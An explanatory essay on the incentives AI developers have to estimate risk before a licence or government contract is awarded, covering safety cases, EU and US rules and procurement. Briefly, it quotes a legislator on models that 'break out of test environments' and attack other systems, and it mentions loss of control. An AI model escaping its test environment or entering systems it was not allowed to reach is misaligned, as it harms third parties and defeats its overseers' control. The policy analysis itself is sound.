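# Incentives for AI developers to estimate risk before a licence or contract is awarded

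## What a risk estimate before award is, and who decides on it

The company that built an AI system often decides alone whether it is safe enough to put into use. In other cases, the company needs a licence from a regulator to release the system or a contract from a government department to supply it. The regulator or department must then judge harm that has not happened yet, and it gets most of its information about that harm from the company seeking the licence or contract.

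Suppose a developer has finished training a new general-purpose model and wants to sell access to it from next month, and a regulator must decide whether to allow it. The developer has months of test results and knows which tests its staff skipped for lack of time, while the regulator has an application file and perhaps a few weeks' access to the model. Regulators in other industries face the same gap. Wilkinson (2002), an Australian offshore safety official, held in *Safety Cases* that the operator of an installation will always know it better than any regulator. AI probably widens the gap, because most machine learning experts work in companies and universities. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, saw the shortage of such expertise in government as a central difficulty for any American licensing scheme.

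An *award* is the decision to let a developer go ahead by granting a licence, a release approval or a contract. The *award authority* is the regulator or public buyer that makes this decision. A *pre-award estimate* is any statement of the system's risk, in numbers or in argument, that the developer submits beforehand. Most of the debate concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually define by the amount of computing used to train them. Smith distinguishes three points at which a government could require a licence: when a developer sets up its computing hardware, when it trains the model and when it deploys it. At the first two points there is no finished model to test, so any estimate has to rest on forecasts.

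### What the developer submits

The simplest pre-award estimate is a *risk estimate*: a statement of how likely a harm is and how large it would be, with its uncertainty. With invented figures, one might read:

- Harm: a cyberattack that the model makes possible and that does more than $1 billion of damage.
- Likelihood: 1 in 2,000 over the first year of release.
- Uncertainty: the true figure probably lies between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200.

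These three lines give the authority no reason to believe them. Supplying the reasons is the job of a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the standard definition from British defence: a structured argument, with a body of evidence behind it, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The claim states what the authority should believe. The evidence is the test results, expert reports and other facts. The argument is what *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls a rule that forms the bridge between the two. For the same imaginary model:

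- Claim: in its first year on the company's own servers, the model will not push the chance of such an attack above 1 in 1,000.
- Argument: the attack takes skills that the model lacks, and a year of better tools and prompts will not close the gap.
- Evidence: capability evaluations, a report by outside testers, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's scores.

A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something dangerous, in this case break into a defended network. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk (or a substitute measure) that a system must meet to be approved.

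*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a far stricter criterion. In its illustration, a model poses unacceptable risk if its yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher. Nobody can observe a rate that low by testing a new model, so the developer instead lists dangerous capabilities as red lines, shows that the model does not cross them, and argues that a model on the safe side of the lines could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The sketch adds a buffer for a year of expected improvements, and the developer must write a new case once the model has improved beyond that buffer. If the lines are in the wrong place, a model can pass every test and the authority can still make a *false approval*, which is an award to a system that does not meet the acceptance criterion.

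There is often no stated criterion that a risk estimate must meet. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks for testing and controlling their most capable models. The risk thresholds in these frameworks were often implicit. A reader could infer them from the company's actions, such as delaying a release or restricting access, but would find no measured level of harm that prompted those actions. An authority that receives an estimate under such a framework has no stated level of harm to compare it with.

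In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker rules on it. The reviewer may be a team inside the company or an outside auditor. Some proposals would give the job to an *independent verification organisation*, a private body that government licenses or registers to audit AI developers. A regulator can also both review and decide. When a company decides alone, its board or executives make the decision, but the company may still owe the public an explanation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to European rules that require developers to report their reasons for going ahead. Whoever decides, the burden of proof lies with the developer. The system counts as unsafe until the safety case shows otherwise, and a list of good practices the developer followed is not enough to show that.

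### Where the safety case comes from

The method grew out of British industrial accidents. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act, and its nuclear inspectorate, to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 required every nuclear plant to have a licence before it could operate, and Wilkinson notes that one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case. The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a disaster at Seveso in Italy in 1976. By 1984, British manufacturers who handled dangerous substances in large quantities had to write safety reports on their own sites.

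Offshore oil adopted the safety case late, after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded in 1988 and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed the method, and regulations of 1992 put some of his principal recommendations into law, according to HSE (1995), the British safety regulator. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, describes the central requirement that an operator submit a safety case for each installation and have it accepted before operations began. This fully qualifies as a pre-award estimate. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, also assesses safety cases earlier in a project, for new designs for which nobody yet holds a licence. Military and civil aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles have adopted the method too.

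Older safety law specified which guards a factory had to fit and when to inspect them. After the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine their own hazards. Safety case regimes instead set a goal, in Britain a risk "as low as is reasonably practicable", and left the operator to show how it would meet that goal. Wilkinson thought the main benefit came from preparing the case. In one of his examples, the operator of a 1970s oil platform noticed while writing its safety case that long stretches of pressure relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. Although safety cases are widely used, Buhl and colleagues, who favour them, concede that there is little empirical proof that they work. Most practitioners think they do.

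AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but only part of the practice, according to Feakins and colleagues. In the older industries, a safety case starts with the design and lasts until decommissioning. Most published safety cases for AI are made at the point of release and argue from tests that found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues point out that an airliner is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is a small part of the proof. A developer that first assembles its case at the point of release has already spent the training budget, and has a strong incentive to conclude that the system is safe to release.

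### Licences and contracts

Licences and contracts, the two main kinds of award, put different pressures on the risk estimate. A licence usually sets a threshold, and everyone who meets it may go ahead. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm may not sell a product until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. American regulators approve aircraft types and medicines this way, and approving one company's product does not stop them from approving another's. Bidders compete for a contract, and usually one wins.

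European law makes the same distinction. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), its general law on public procurement, excludes schemes in which every operator that fulfils the conditions may perform the task "without any selectivity", and gives licences for medicines as an example. Whether the rules apply depends on selection, whatever the parties call the document they sign. In its Falk Pharma judgment, which the procurement lawyer Sanchez-Graells quotes, the EU's Court of Justice considered a public body that would sign a supply contract with any supplier that accepted its terms. The court held that the procurement rules did not need to control such a scheme, because choosing a successful tenderer is intrinsic to what those rules govern. A government that let every AI supplier that met fixed safety conditions onto an approved list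 would therefore be running something closer to a licensing scheme.

An applicant for a licence must show that its risk is below the acceptance criterion, and gains little by showing that it is far below. It is therefore tempted to stop investigating once the application looks good enough, especially if a rival may reach the market first. If the regulator refuses, the applicant can normally fix the fault and apply again. A bidder for a contract has no fixed threshold to meet. Where safety counts towards the score, it must look safer than the other bidders, and a candid bidder can lose to an optimistic one whose system is no better. Losing bidders also cannot recover what they spent on their estimates.

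Buyers may be less able than regulators to see through any of this. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, considered a fictional robot maker that wants a frontier AI agent to write the code for its products. The company has to argue that its robots will be safe around people, and it could support that argument with a safety case for the AI model inside the agent. But they found that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available to customers. A ministry that builds a service on somebody else's model lacks the same evidence for its own safety argument.

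### Underinvestment and overstatement

A pre-award estimate can fail through underinvestment or overstatement. *Underinvestment* means the developer spends less on finding out the risk than would be worthwhile for society. *Overstatement* means the developer claims more safety than the evidence supports, by error, selection or deceit.

A company can invest far too little in estimating risk without lying to anyone, as happened with an American medicine in 1937. *Certified Safe* recounts that the S.E. Massengill company made a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. Its laboratory cleared the product after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates. Nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until patients had died. A medical association's laboratory then found that it contained a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time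 inspectors recovered the remaining stock. The next year Congress passed a law requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

The safety case for the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had both failures. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, looks back on it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The original manufacturers wrote the safety case for several hundred thousand pounds, without any help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The finished document described the aircraft as safe, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. He found that military safety cases of the time tended to give "the answer which the customer or designer wants".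 The Nimrod case shows that spending a lot on a safety case is poor evidence that anyone has examined the risks, although this one was written after the aircraft had been flying for decades, not before a first award.

Requiring developers to report what they find, and punishing them if they hide it, can curb overstatement but make underinvestment worse. Suppose a developer has done enough testing to win an approval worth $100 million to it. A deeper investigation would cost $2 million and have a 1 in 20 chance of finding a serious fault. By catching such faults early, it would save the company an average of $4 million in accident costs that the company would otherwise bear. If the company may keep the result to itself and fix the fault quietly, it gains $2 million on average by investigating, so it will. Now suppose it must report the fault and the authority will then refuse the approval.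 Investigating now carries a further expected loss of $5 million, a twentieth of $100 million. This would leave the company $3 million worse off on average, so it will not investigate. A heavier fine for concealment does not help, because it only makes the duty to report harder to escape.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012) modelled this for consumer goods in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. A firm does not know how harmful its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of a firm that discloses nothing, since it may never have investigated. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers learn everything the firm knows, but fewer firms investigate because the information is worth less to them. Either rule can be better for society. In the extreme case, mandatory disclosure is "self-defeating"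 because firms have little to disclose.

The result also applies to awards, except that an authority can reject an application with no test results, whereas a consumer may still buy from a firm that discloses nothing. The developer then chooses how thoroughly to investigate. Once it has done the minimum testing needed to win a licence, another test can do little to help the application and may cause it to fail. If an authority tries to encourage investigation by letting developers keep bad results private, they will test more but report a more favourable selection of the results.

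Polinsky and Shavell argue that a duty to disclose would do no damage if the state could dictate exactly which investigations firms carry out. In practice, regulators know too little to write such orders well. American rules, for instance, require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for heavier riders.

It is hard to establish how strongly real companies respond to this incentive, because research that a company never commissioned leaves no trace. The nearest thing to direct testimony comes from Meta, a social media company. *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*, a news report, describes allegations by six researchers that after Congress began to scrutinise the company in 2021, its lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research on the safety of its virtual reality products. The researchers said the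 aim was to "establish plausible deniability". Meta disputes this. If the account is right, the company limited what it learned about the safety of its products because bad findings could be used against it.

### Who bears the loss

Economists who study procurement have long asked a similar question, namely who should pay to estimate a project's cost before the parties commit to it. Krähmer and Strausz (2011), in *Optimal Procurement Contracts with Pre-Project Planning*, found that even the best contract a buyer can write distorts the search for information, with too much effort going into avoiding cost overruns and too little into avoiding the cancellation of worthwhile projects.

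Safety adds a difficulty that this work could mostly leave aside. When a bridge runs $50 million over budget, the builder or the city pays, so at least one of them had a reason to want an honest estimate at the start. But when a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm falls on the patients. *Certified Safe* lists "highly distributed risks despite concentrated rewards" among the features that make harm from frontier AI more likely. A developer that wants the sale and a department that wants the system can both be content with an estimate that is too low, and the people who would suffer from the error take no part in the negotiation. A regulator is supposed to represent their interests, but it relies on the file the developer provides.

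## What developers must show before a model may be released

As of December 2026, no statute in the European Union or the United States makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept its risk estimate before releasing a frontier model. European rules come closest, because they expect the developer to estimate the risk and compare it with a criterion, but the developer chooses the criterion and makes the decision itself. Three American states require developers to publish what they assessed. The US federal government has no law governing model releases, but in 2026 it has repeatedly held models back on grounds it keeps secret.

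Release rules fall into four grades, according to what they demand of the estimate:

- *No duty*: the developer may release the model without assessing its risk, or has only made a promise that nobody can enforce.
- *Publication*: the developer must publish what it assessed and found, but decides for itself how much to assess.
- *Estimation*: the developer must estimate the risk and compare it with a stated criterion, and then decides for itself whether to release.
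- *Approval*: an authority can refuse the release if the evidence of safety does not satisfy it.

### Europe: an estimate without an approval

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, test it by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks.

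The EU AI Act does not specify how thorough the work required by Article 55 must be. The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission by other means that it does.

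For each model, a signatory first identifies the systemic risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It then compares the result with "risk tiers" that it has defined itself, mainly by what a model can do, and it must leave a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

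This puts the code in the estimation grade, although it accepts rather loose estimates. A signatory may state a risk as a probability, as a square on a risk matrix or in words. The developer in the earlier example could report a 1 in 2,000 chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, or call such an attack "unlikely but severe". The second answer takes less work, and no later event could prove it wrong.

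The signatory sets all this out in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must contain:

- a description of the model and how it behaves;
- the reasons for going ahead, including why the remaining risks are acceptable and how large the safety margin is;
- the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would stop holding;
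- an account of how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks;
- any reports from independent outside evaluators, whom the code requires in most cases.

The third item is the most useful to a regulator. If a developer writes "this holds as long as the model cannot run unsupervised for more than a day", the AI Office knows to watch for signs after release that the model can.

The developer must submit its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim report without delay that gives its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office may therefore not see the full evidence until three weeks after the public has started using the model.

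The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to respond to its report before releasing the model, and silence from the Office does not mean that it agrees with the report or has approved the model. The Commission can later demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A risk estimate made under the European rules therefore helps the developer answer questions the Commission may ask later, and how much the developer will spend on it depends on how closely it expects the AI Office to read it.

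### Three states: publish what you assessed

ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, says three states require frontier developers by law to have safety frameworks. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 (Transformer, *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*).

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to recognise a dangerous model. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk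 that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Nobody approves the developer's report, and SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing. A developer that runs only three tests complies if it reports them truthfully. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. It therefore discourages developers from misrepresenting risk but does little to make them invest in estimating it.

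The law also binds a developer to its own framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This unintentionally encourages vague commitments. A promise not to release any model that scores above 40% on a named test is easy to enforce, so a cautious lawyer will prefer a promise to take "appropriate measures", which is very hard to enforce. That wording gives the company's own staff no figure to test against.

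New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To comply, a developer would have had to judge how large the risk was. The final law drops the ban and follows California's approach. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

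### Washington: permission without a statute

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), its central provision called for a group led by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, because an executive order cannot create a licensing scheme or new penalties unless Congress has already granted the power. The White House later said it would keep the framework secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

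A developer has no formal obligation to the federal government, but practice has been different. In August ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". De Mooy reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks, and that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. She thinks developers go along with the process because they expect resisting to be worse for them. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, which seems fair, but it is unusual because in other industries an applicant for a licence submits a case and the authority rules on it. Here the developer hands over the model and officials test it, and there is no published rule on whether the developer's own risk estimate counts.

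The second federal instrument is an accord that Trump signed in September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

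In early December the White House set deadlines for the commitments. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state agency's report, quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls that keep its models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The announced commitments do not require companies to wait for the auditor before releasing a model, and they set no risk threshold for the auditor to apply. The accord therefore belongs in the no-duty grade, though an auditor with real access could find things that a company would not have looked for.

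Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, objected to relying on voluntary safeguards in October, arguing that profit and competition defeat them because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. The objection is especially strong for risk estimates, because testing takes time as well as money. A developer that spends six weeks on testing while its rival spends two gives the rival a four-week lead.

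### The bills before Congress

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before political opinion in Washington turned against regulation. By the end of 2026, opinion had shifted back towards regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

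All three are recent or in flux:

- **MONITOR Act.** Schiff announced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The draft is the current version.
- **FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July as H.R. 9925. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had not appeared.

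A new Congress begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would set up a full licensing regime, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

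The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Internal use matters because some harm occurs before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs complaining of models that "break out of test environments" and attack other companies' systems.

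Evaluators working inside the company would know more than most regulators, so they could better dictate which investigations it carries out, as Polinsky and Shavell's argument requires. But developers might leave the search for danger to the government's staff and stop paying for it themselves. The draft's liability rule would give them a reason to keep searching, since it would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

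The FRONTIER Act requires the least. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which is the best documented. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report, including its risk assessments, before or at release. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years would also have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would have to retain an independent verification organisation to judge continuously whether they keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

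The July version defines that level by requiring a developer's precautions to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a true acceptance criterion, but a lenient one. In the earlier example, a 1 in 2,000 chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $500,000 a year. At the pessimistic end of the range, 1 in 200, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and almost any commercially successful model brings benefits greater than that. The developer would therefore pass without narrowing its estimate. The criterion would affect release decisions only for harms many times larger, where estimates are also least reliable.

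To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to find in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. This reverses the burden of proof in a safety case, where the developer must persuade a regulator that its model is safe and gets no licence if it has not investigated. When the government must instead show that a model is dangerous, a developer that has not investigated has produced no evidence that could be used against it. The July bill partly corrects for this by giving verification organisations access to the largest developers' unredacted records at any time. These organisations would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

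Anthropic's draft bill, AEGIS, would let a court decide whether to halt a model. A developer would at least learn what evidence had counted against it, but the model would still stay on the market until somebody persuaded a judge to halt it.

The November version of the FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that offer more protection than the federal one. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, was a June discussion draft by the same two sponsors that would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the November version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement,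 in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

In the table, the figures for the FRONTIER Act come from the July version, and those for the state laws from California unless marked.

| Regime and grade | Trigger | Required content | Who checks | Who can refuse | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code (in force): estimation | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Model Report with risk estimates, the developer's own tiers and its reasons for going ahead | AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases | Nobody before release; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
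| State laws (California, New York, Illinois): publication | More than 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework; summary of risk assessments at release | State authorities, afterwards | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation; New York up to $3 million for repeats |
| Executive Order 14409: no duty on paper, approval in practice | Unpublished | Access to the model for up to 30 days | Group led by the National Security Agency | Federal officials, by pressure or export controls | None in the order; delay or shutdown in practice |
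| White House accord: no duty | Signature | Internal controls and an external auditor | The companies' auditors | Nobody | None |
| MONITOR Act (bill): approval | Release of an advanced model | Evaluation before release | Independent verification organisations | New Commerce regulator | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft): approval | Internal use or release of a frontier model | Compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Civil penalties; liability to third parties |
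| FRONTIER Act (bill): publication, and estimation for the largest developers | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties by revenue and spending | Transparency report; framework | Auditors; independent verification organisations | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order |

The triggers in the EU AI Act, the state laws and the FRONTIER Act depend on training compute, which a developer knows in advance and an outsider can roughly check. De Mooy warns that compute is a screen and does not define risk. A developer can plan a training run to stay just under the threshold, better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same compute, and further training that uses little compute can change what a model can do without crossing the threshold. A dangerous model trained efficiently enough would therefore need no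 risk estimate. The July version of the FRONTIER Act makes this harder to fix, because it authorises the regulator to raise the threshold but mentions no power to lower it.

### Why secret criteria make an estimate worth less

Approval rules ought to give the strongest reason to estimate risk well, since a poor estimate can cost the developer its release. This works only if a better estimate raises the chance of approval. Let *V* be what the release is worth to the developer, *c* the cost of a better estimate, *p*₀ the chance of approval with the cheap estimate and *p*₁ the chance with the better one. The better estimate is worth buying when

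(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *c*.

Suppose a release is worth $100 million and a thorough study of cyberattack risk costs $2 million. If the authority publishes a criterion asking for such a study, the developer expects the study to raise its chance of approval from 70% to 90%, which is worth $20 million on average. If the authority keeps its criteria secret, the developer may see only a 1 in 20 chance that officials will take the study into account. The expected rise in the chance of approval then falls from 20 percentage points to one, which is worth $1 million, so the developer will not pay for the study.

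The company may well spend the money on something other than the study. De Mooy observes that discretion "rests on relationships", and too often on politics. If $1 million of lobbying would raise the chance of approval by five points, lobbying returns $5 million, while the study returns $1 million. A discretionary process can therefore lead a company to work hard for approval without learning anything more about its model.

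The calculation leaves out other reasons to investigate, such as fear of lawsuits or concern about what the model might do. A developer that would have done the study for those reasons will still do it. Secret criteria remove only the extra incentive that the approval decision was supposed to provide.

In June 2026, a government order halted Anthropic's models for 19 days. The models were already in service, and customers learned without warning that a government decision could cut off an important supplier. De Mooy says the government had published neither criteria nor a path for reinstatement. Other developers could therefore conclude only that a halt was possible. If the government had announced that Anthropic's evidence on a particular danger was too thin, and had lifted the order when better evidence arrived, every developer would have learned what to study before its next release.

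The case supports the argument's premise that outsiders could not tell which evidence mattered. It does not show that any developer then spent less on estimating risk, and nobody has published figures that would settle this. Officials may also have told Anthropic privately what evidence they wanted, giving it a good reason to produce that evidence which other developers lacked. More generally, companies may know the framework's criteria even though the public does not. If every developer has read them, secrecy weakens the incentive much less than the example above suggests, and the greater problem is that nobody else can judge whether the criteria are any good.

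The halt did make refusal credible, which a published criterion alone would not. California can fine a developer for a misleading report but cannot keep a model off the market. A developer that has watched a competitor lose 19 days of business knows that the federal government is able and willing to do so. If officials tied that threat to a known standard, it would probably improve risk estimates more than anything in the state laws.

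### The case for secrecy

The government has serious reasons to keep some of its tests and criteria secret. If it published a detailed list of the cyberattack skills it tests for, hostile states would learn what it can detect and what it fears. Some tests may draw on unrepaired weaknesses in real systems. Developers could also train their models to pass published test questions, so a good score would no longer mean that a model was safe. And models change so quickly that a criterion written in June may be out of date by December, which is a reason to leave officials some discretion.

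An authority can improve developers' risk estimates by keeping secret which dangers it will test for. Suppose it is worried about ten dangers and has time to test for only one. If it announces its choice, developers will study that danger, but if it publishes the list and keeps its choice secret, they have reason to study all ten. Without the list, they would have little reason to study any of them, like students who don't know the subject of an exam.

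De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release, and proposes much the same division. For decades, the American government has published the encryption key lengths and computing performance figures at which export controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it would publish the categories of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence it applies, but keep its tests secret. Each review would end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, from release to restriction, with written reasons that refer to the published standards, so developers could learn from one another's cases. But De Mooy cites reports that days after the June order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

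One of De Mooy's proposals could weaken the incentive to estimate risk well. She wants a maximum length for each review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also lets a developer submit little evidence and wait for the deadline. To prevent that, the time limit would have to start only once the authority had accepted the file as complete. De Mooy notes that the present process does not define when the 30 days begin.

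The MONITOR Act would give federal approval a legal basis, but a developer deciding whether to pay for another $2 million study would still need to know what the regulator expects in a successful application.

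## What suppliers of AI must show before a government contract is awarded

A government buying an AI system can demand a risk estimate from bidders without passing a law, because it sets the terms for bids. The main US federal rules on AI purchases require agencies to collect documents from bidders and test the systems they offer, but do not require agencies to ask how likely those systems are to cause harm. Most safety duties begin after the contract is signed.

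### Where a buyer could ask for an estimate

Imagine a public health agency that wants an AI system to read patients' messages and pass the urgent ones to a nurse. The main danger is that the system misses an emergency. The agency could ask about that danger at five points in the purchase:

- *Eligibility*: it could admit only companies whose systems an outsider has tested for missed emergencies.
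- *Proposal*: it could ask each bidder how often its system will miss an emergency, with a range and the evidence.
- *Scoring*: it could give points for a low or well-supported estimate, perhaps after correcting the bidders' figures for optimism.
- *Testing before award*: it could run the systems on messages that the bidders have never seen.
- *Contract terms*: it could make the winner promise a maximum rate of missed emergencies, report failures or submit to further tests.

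A company can put off any risk study that is due only after the contract is awarded, although bidders can read the contract terms in advance, so a heavy penalty might make a careful company investigate early. Suppose the study costs $1 million and four bidders are equally likely to win. Doing the study before bidding costs a company $1 million whether or not it wins, while waiting costs it $250,000 on average, because it pays for the study only if it wins. The company will therefore wait unless the study would improve its chance of winning, might persuade it not to bid, or comes with a payment for losing bidders.

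Waiting until after the award to estimate risk also makes the estimate less useful to the agency. If the winner discovers a serious fault six months into the contract, the agency will already have turned away the other bidders, and starting again would take time and money.

### American civilian agencies

The main rules for civilian purchases come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets out duties for each stage of a purchase. It applies to contracts whose solicitation (the invitation to bid) went out on or after 30 September 2025, but excludes the intelligence agencies and AI for national security systems. The White House's list of such memoranda included no replacement as of late June 2026.

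M-25-22 makes the agency responsible for identifying risks. Before inviting bids, a team of agency specialists lists the potential risks and judges whether the planned use is "high-impact". That category includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect human life, civil rights or access to government services, so the patient-message system would probably qualify. Where practicable, the agency must tell bidders if the planned use is high-impact. It should also require suppliers to provide enough descriptive information for the agency to complete its impact assessment.

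This is the closest M-25-22 comes to a pre-award risk estimate from the bidder, but a supplier can describe its training data and its system's intended use without estimating any risk. The memorandum also does not require suppliers to submit this information with their bids.

Once proposals are in, the agency must test the systems "to the greatest extent practicable", and should look for risks that it had not listed. This testing is a useful check because the bidder does not choose the questions, but a test short enough to fit into a bidding schedule mostly finds common failures. For example, an agency might accept one missed emergency in 5,000 and test each system on 1,000 emergency messages. A system that misses one in 1,000, five times the acceptable rate, would still have a 37% chance of missing none in the test. To catch it reliably, the agency would need a much longer test or the evidence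 that the developer had already gathered, which M-25-22 does not require bidders to provide.

The memorandum's most demanding testing rules apply after a contract is awarded. Contracts must let the agency regularly evaluate the system's performance and risks, and any independent evaluation must use data that the supplier cannot see. If the supplier does the testing, its results must, where practicable, be detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce. An agency could apply the same rules to proposals to learn about weaknesses while it can still choose another bidder.

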